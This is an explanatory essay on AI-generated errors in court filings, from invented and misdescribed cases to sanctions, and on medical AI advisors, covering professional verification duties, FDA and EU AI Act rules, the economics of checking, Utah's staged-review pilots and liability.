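In January 2026 the plaintiffs in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief with fabricated quotations. The defendants pointed out the fabrications five days later. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted that he had used AI to revise the text, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's check, and filed a corrected brief. Will (2026) explains in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that Rollo had removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the law.

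For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest, such as company directors) almost always have a financial stake in the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. Rollo told the court that his authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have raised the matter with him first. The judge, Will, replied that there was nothing to negotiate about false citations.

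According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was running its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had used the tool to draft and condense arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without reading the authorities himself. After the defendants objected, he still needed to compare each decision with the sentence it was supposed to support, but he seems to have treated the fabrications as a punctuation problem.

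On 13 November Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She spared the firm because it had a written policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees. The plaintiffs had already won the underlying dispute, Brinsa notes, so the false citations apparently did them no lasting harm. Lacey's lawyers had apologized fully and escaped personal penalties, but their client lost the ruling, so sanctions are a poor measure of harm to clients.

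### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

A *Texas Lawyer* headline that Robert links to suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. That would fit the tests of research tools, in which current models with search seldom fail solely because of a bad link. An AI tool connected to a database of decisions is less likely to invent a decision, but it can still misread the ones it retrieves.

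Misdescribed cases aren't new, though. Avianca's lawyers complained in 2023 that the few real decisions they could find didn't support Mata's points. In April 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that a motion had cited a real decision about whether to dismiss a lawsuit as if it concerned disputes over evidence. Misdescriptions may be easier to notice now that filings contain fewer invented cases. Nobody seems to have published a count by type of error over time, so the shift toward misdescribed cases is plausible but not established.

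If it is happening, it weakens the good news in Charlotin's figures, because a misdescribed case is harder to catch than an invented one. Each of the three court cases needed a different check:

| Error | Example | What exposes it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese*, in *Mata* | Looking up the citation | Asking the chatbot |
| Invented quotation from a real case | *National Steel Products*, in *Lacey* | Searching the opinion for the quoted words | Looking up the citation |
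| Real case misdescribed | *Perconti*, in *Leiske* | Reading the opinion | Looking up the citation or searching for quotations |

Rollo's correction made his errors harder for software to detect. A program that compares quotations with the original opinions would have flagged the first version, but it would have had nothing to compare in the second.

Hicks describes a free tool from the Free Law Project that looks up one citation at a time, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. It flags those it can't find, which may include some real ones that aren't in the collection. The organisation is also building a free citator, since lawyers usually have to pay for one. The lookup tool would have flagged *Varghese* within seconds, but Schwartz's own search had already failed to find the case.

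Reading an opinion takes far longer than looking up its citation. Looking up the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief would take less than half an hour at one minute each, but reading all the opinions would take nine hours at 20 minutes each, and Copeland had a trial to prepare. This probably explains why lawyers delegate the reading or skip it. Langham (2026) reports that one firm that had filed AI errors now requires a PDF of the opinion behind every quotation. That should stop invented quotations, and someone at least has to obtain the opinion, but the rule can't ensure that anyone reads it.

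AI detectors can't replace this reading because, as Brinsa points out, they address who wrote a text, not whether its account of the law is right. But they may help measure how often AI is used. Stanford researchers studied 127,518 complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma, using known hallucination cases to calibrate their method of detecting AI-written text. Such work could eventually provide the number of AI-written filings, which is still needed to calculate an error rate.

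### Why medicine has no equivalent record

Doctors rarely have an opponent checking their work for mistakes, as lawyers do. Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to challenge the false citations, and the defendants in *Leiske* took five days. In a clinic, nobody else receives a copy of the doctor's question or the AI's answer. The patient's record is confidential and may not mention that the doctor consulted an AI advisor.

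Suppose the man with anemia in the earlier example gets only the iron tablets the advisor recommended, and another doctor finds his bowel cancer two years later. His medical record shows a reasonable prescription and a late diagnosis, but not what the advisor omitted, and nobody has a particular reason to ask. Even someone who did ask would struggle to show that the advice caused the harm, since the man might have refused the examination, or the cancer might already have been incurable. A fake citation in a court filing, by contrast, is an error regardless of how the client's case turns out.

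No medical counterpart to Charlotin's database seems to exist. Hospitals collect error reports but usually keep them confidential so that staff will report honestly. The US Food and Drug Administration takes reports of harm from medical devices, but much of the software that only informs a doctor's decision doesn't count as a device. General registers of AI incidents can record only what becomes public. One of them, the Bureau of AI, finds incidents through news feeds. Its entry on the *Leiske* fine, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), states that nobody had reported what the errors were, although Will had described them in a public order four months earlier. A register like that would miss nearly all errors in clinics.

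No published malpractice judgment seems to hold a doctor liable for following an LLM advisor's answer. The lack of judgments is weak evidence of safety, because malpractice claims often take years, many settle confidentially, and most doctors started using these tools only recently.

The lack of medical cases therefore doesn't show that doctors check more carefully than lawyers. Finding medical errors takes deliberate work, as in the Kenyan trial, where independent reviewers examined every death and hospitalization. Hospitals that connect an advisor to their electronic records could do something similar on a larger scale by keeping each question and answer with the patient's file and having physicians review a random sample, as well as the cases that went badly. The random sample would give them an error rate, which Charlotin's database can't provide for law.

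## What professional rules require of the person who checks

Both professions allow AI advisors because they assume a licensed person will review the advice, but earlier evidence gives reason to doubt that this review works well. Even doctors trained in using AI did much worse when its advice contained planted errors, and in *Lacey*, a retired judge's first check missed most of the errors.

### The lawyer's duty to verify

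In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion is advisory and mostly applies existing duties. To be competent, a lawyer must understand a tool's limits and must not hand over professional judgment to it. How much of the output the lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task.

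The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest. The opinion is stricter about anything that goes to a court: the lawyer must review the analysis and citations, and correct any misstatement of law or failure to include controlling authority.

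The opinion also suggests that a tool made for lawyers may need less checking, especially if the lawyer has had good experience with it. Neither is a very safe reason to check less. Two months earlier, Westlaw's AI tool had hallucinated on a third of the Stanford questions, and a lawyer who has never noticed an error may have missed some.

The High Court's ruling in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is less flexible. Lawyers in England and Wales who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or go to court. The same duty applies when they rely on AI research done by someone else. The court compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work.

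The judgment covers two cases of actual or suspected AI use. In one, a barrister argued that a London council had to house a homeless man while it reviewed its decision about him. She cited a decision, *El Gendi*, that doesn't exist, under a reference number that belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide housing during a review, but the section uses the word "may". Searching for the case would have exposed the fake citation, but not the misstatement of the Act, which could be caught only by reading the statute. In the other case, according to the law firm Linklaters, the claimant relied on 45 decisions, 18 of which didn't exist. The claimant had done the research himself, and his solicitor had not checked it.

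The court's powers range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, and it held that criticism alone would rarely be enough. The solicitor in the housing case went before his regulator even though the court had no reason to suspect him of deliberate deception, according to 11KBW (2025), the chambers of the barrister who represented him. The court also told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures to prevent such errors, and warned that it would ask about these measures in future cases.

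Further rules may follow. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, set up a working group on AI after the judgment, New Law Journal reports. Colin Birss, a senior judge, has suggested that lawyers might have to certify that a document contains no AI-generated content or that they have verified it. A certificate would show who is responsible for errors, but it may not lead to much more checking, because American lawyers already certify their filings by signing them, and five lawyers signed the faulty filings in *Lexos v. Overstock*.

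### When a doctor's review replaces the regulator's

In American medicine, the possibility of human review also helps decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Software can be a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence that a device is safe and effective before anyone sells it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* set out the four conditions:

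1. The software does not analyze medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so its maker doesn't have to show the FDA how often its advice is right. In effect, the doctor's opportunity to check the advice replaces the FDA's review. The makers of OpenEvidence and similar products presumably rely on this exclusion.

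*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The FDA issued it on 6 January and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. According to CITI Program, a compliance training provider, the agency recommends that makers describe in plain language the intended patients, the data behind the software, the results of clinical validation and the known limitations. The software should also point out missing or unusual patient information.

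According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026*, the FDA's guidance warns that people over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when they lack time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore generally fails the fourth condition. The 2022 version treated urgency under the third condition, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that this change makes little practical difference. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

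The FDA has become more lenient in one respect. In 2022 it generally treated software as a medical device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options, partly because of automation bias. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition is a poor fit for LLM advisors. A doctor can open the cited papers, but the recommendation may not be based on them, because the model also draws on its training. A doctor also cannot review the basis for a recommendation that the advisor never made, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM*. The condition also depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so a product can meet it even if most doctors never open a source.

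Covington adds that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". Someone treating a cardiac arrest can't stop to read a trial report. A routine appointment isn't an emergency, but a doctor who has 11 minutes for one, the median in the Kenyan trial, can't read many reports either.

### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts more responsibility on the maker of a high-risk AI system, who must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard its advice and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

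This is better than assuming that a person who can check will do so, but awareness is a modest goal, since even trained doctors followed planted errors.

The duty doesn't cover every advisor. Software that EU law treats as a medical device needing outside certification is generally high-risk under the Act. Tandem Health's *European clinical decision support alternatives to OpenEvidence*, a vendor's page, describes AI-based clinical decision support as high-risk, but that isn't true of every clinical decision support tool. The Act also lists as high-risk the systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not those that help lawyers, perhaps because a judge may still catch a lawyer's mistake.

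None of these duties applies yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, so it will apply to most medical AI advisors.

OpenEvidence withdrew its service from the EU and the UK in April 2026, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. In a notice on its website, the company blames "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and mentions the AI Act among other rules, but doesn't identify any requirement it couldn't meet. The Act can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in the UK and its high-risk duties hadn't started. Existing medical device law may have mattered more, since neither the EU nor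 the UK has a close equivalent of the American exclusion. European doctors can still put the same questions to a general-purpose model, so the withdrawal doesn't necessarily make their patients safer.

### When checking costs more than it saves

A duty to check everything can use up the time that an advisor saves. Suppose that a legal question takes three hours without AI, one hour to find six relevant decisions and two hours to read them at 20 minutes each. An advisor finds the decisions and drafts an answer in five minutes. The time saved is then

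180 − 5 − 20n minutes

where *n* is the number of cited decisions that the lawyer reads. If the answer cites the same six, the lawyer saves 55 minutes. If it cites nine, reading them all takes three hours, and the lawyer would have finished sooner without the advisor.

If the lawyer reads only the passage behind each citation, at five minutes each, the nine passages take 45 minutes and the lawyer saves more than two hours. But this wouldn't have exposed the error about camping in Missouri, because the *Byrd* opinion describes the law accurately before striking it down.

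The law students who used GPT-4 finished sooner, but their times include only the checking they chose to do, which may have been less than a court would expect. Even if AI does save time, the lawyer may not earn more from it, because under Opinion 512 a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the time actually spent, including time spent reviewing the AI's work.

Doctors have even less time to check sources. Reading one paper can take 20 minutes, which is longer than many appointments, and the advisor may cite five. A doctor who checked every source would have to see fewer patients, which also does harm.

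### Matching the checking to the risk

One response is to let the amount of checking depend on how often the advisor is wrong and how much a mistake would cost. Reading a source is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the source doesn't support the answer, *d* is the chance that reading it would reveal this, *L* is the loss if nobody notices, and *c* is the cost of reading it. At $300 an hour, 20 minutes of a lawyer's time costs $100. If one source in 20 doesn't support the answer and reading reveals this 80% of the time, the lawyer should read any source on which more than $2,500 depends. If only one in 200 doesn't support the answer, the threshold rises to $25,000. A lawyer relying on a filing deadline for a $500,000 claim should read the source in either case.

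This makes better use of time than treating every answer alike, and it rewards companies for making their tools more accurate. It also fits the contract example in Opinion 512. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* argues that firms should test whether a system suits a particular kind of research before their lawyers rely on it. In its example, an advisor finds a leading competition-law judgment but presents the economic test in it as compulsory when other decisions hold that it isn't, and a lawyer wouldn't catch this error by confirming that the judgment exists.

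The main practical difficulty is that lawyers don't know *p*, because the current Lexis and Westlaw tools lack independent tests. An average would also hide large differences between subjects, such as the gap between health law and family law in Vals AI's tests. The stakes can be just as hard to judge. For example, a question about taking iron tablets for anemia can look routine even when cancer is causing the anemia.

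Lawyers also have an incentive to check too little, because they bear the cost of checking, at least under a fixed fee, while the client bears most of the loss from an error. If lawyers expect to pay only a tenth of that loss, their threshold for checking rises from $2,500 to $25,000, and they will skip checks that their clients would have wanted. A fixed rule that someone must read every authority is wasteful in some cases but much easier to enforce.

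Some professionals object more fundamentally that a person can't be responsible for only part of the advice. The High Court of Justice wrote that courts must be able to rely "without question" on the integrity of the lawyers who appear before them. A lawyer who has checked only one citation in five can't give a court that assurance. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as reaching an answer.

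The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a person can be fully responsible for work while varying how much of it they check. A partner, for example, is responsible for everything a trainee does but doesn't repeat all of it. The positions do conflict over court filings, where the stricter rule makes sense because the judge and the other side also rely on the citations.

Holding the person who checks fully responsible is fair only if they have a realistic chance to check. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A hospital would put doctors in this position if it gave them an advisor to speed up appointments and then expected them to read every source.

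### Utah's staged review

Utah has begun to reduce human review in stages as evidence accumulates. Its pilot with Nolla Health, which started in October 2026, lets an AI system prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. Patients deal with the software directly, so it isn't an advisor, but a hospital or law firm could reduce review in a similar way.

*Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Leib, 2026) describes three stages of physician review in Nolla's pilot. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. After that, until the pilot reaches 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a monthly 10% sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95%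 agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

A hundred patients is a small sample. If physicians disagree with five of the 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If the treatment caused a serious reaction in one patient in 200, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. With 500 patients, that chance falls to 8%. This is probably adequate for acne creams but far too little for chemotherapy.

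The agreement rate is also a measure of concordance, so it has the same weaknesses as Watson for Oncology's figures. The physicians seem to approve prescriptions that the software has already written, so automation bias could raise the rate. A better test would have some of them examine the patient's answers and photographs before seeing the prescription.

A 10% sample can show whether the error rate is rising, but it misses nine in ten individual mistakes unless something else brings them to a physician's attention. A patient whose rash is mistaken for acne might stop using the app without reporting the mistake. A sample also covers only the version of the system it was drawn from, so a firm or hospital that had reduced its checking would need to return to fuller checking after a major update.

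An earlier Utah pilot shows how contentious this approach can be. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and later about 10%. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes a middle phase in which clinicians review each renewal soon after the AI issues it.

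In April, the state's own medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy also reports that the incidents reported up to then carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. Physicians were still approving every renewal at the time, so this is only mildly reassuring and shows little about how safe the system would be without them.

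### Who is liable

Utah's agreement with Nolla also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Companies that offer AI advisors usually disclaim or limit such liability, as OpenEvidence does in its disclaimer.

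In the United States, a doctor is generally liable for malpractice if their care fell below what a competent colleague would have provided and injured the patient. Following an AI advisor is not in itself a defence. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers the possible combinations of good and bad advice and concludes that a doctor who gives standard care is unlikely to be liable, whatever the AI recommended.

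Suppose an AI advisor recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. A doctor who follows this advice and harms the patient is probably liable. A doctor who gives the standard dose instead probably isn't, even if the high dose was right for this patient and the patient does worse without it. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This could change if consulting an advisor becomes part of standard care, because ignoring a correct warning would then be harder to defend.

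Juries may not follow this reasoning exactly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested about 2,000 American adults as mock jurors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. But doctors who rejected advice to depart from standard care saw no similar reduction. Real malpractice cases offer little guidance so far.

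Records may make it easier to prove that a doctor ignored advice. A textbook leaves no record of whether the doctor read the relevant page, but a system like Penda's can log each warning and what the clinician did next. A patient's lawyer could use that log as evidence, and doctors who know this may start accepting doubtful suggestions to protect themselves.

A lawyer's duties to the court and to the client are separate. A judge can penalize a lawyer for a false citation even if it didn't affect the outcome, but a client who sues for negligence must usually show that the case would have gone better without the mistake. No general rule yet requires lawyers to use AI, so a lawyer who ignores an AI advisor's good suggestion is liable only if a competent lawyer would have found the point without the advisor. Opinion 512 says that lawyers may eventually need AI to do some tasks competently.

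The makers' liability is even less settled, but the EU is about to extend it. Under a new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured patient will be able to claim compensation from the maker of a defective program without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help a client who loses a lawsuit because of an AI advisor's mistake.
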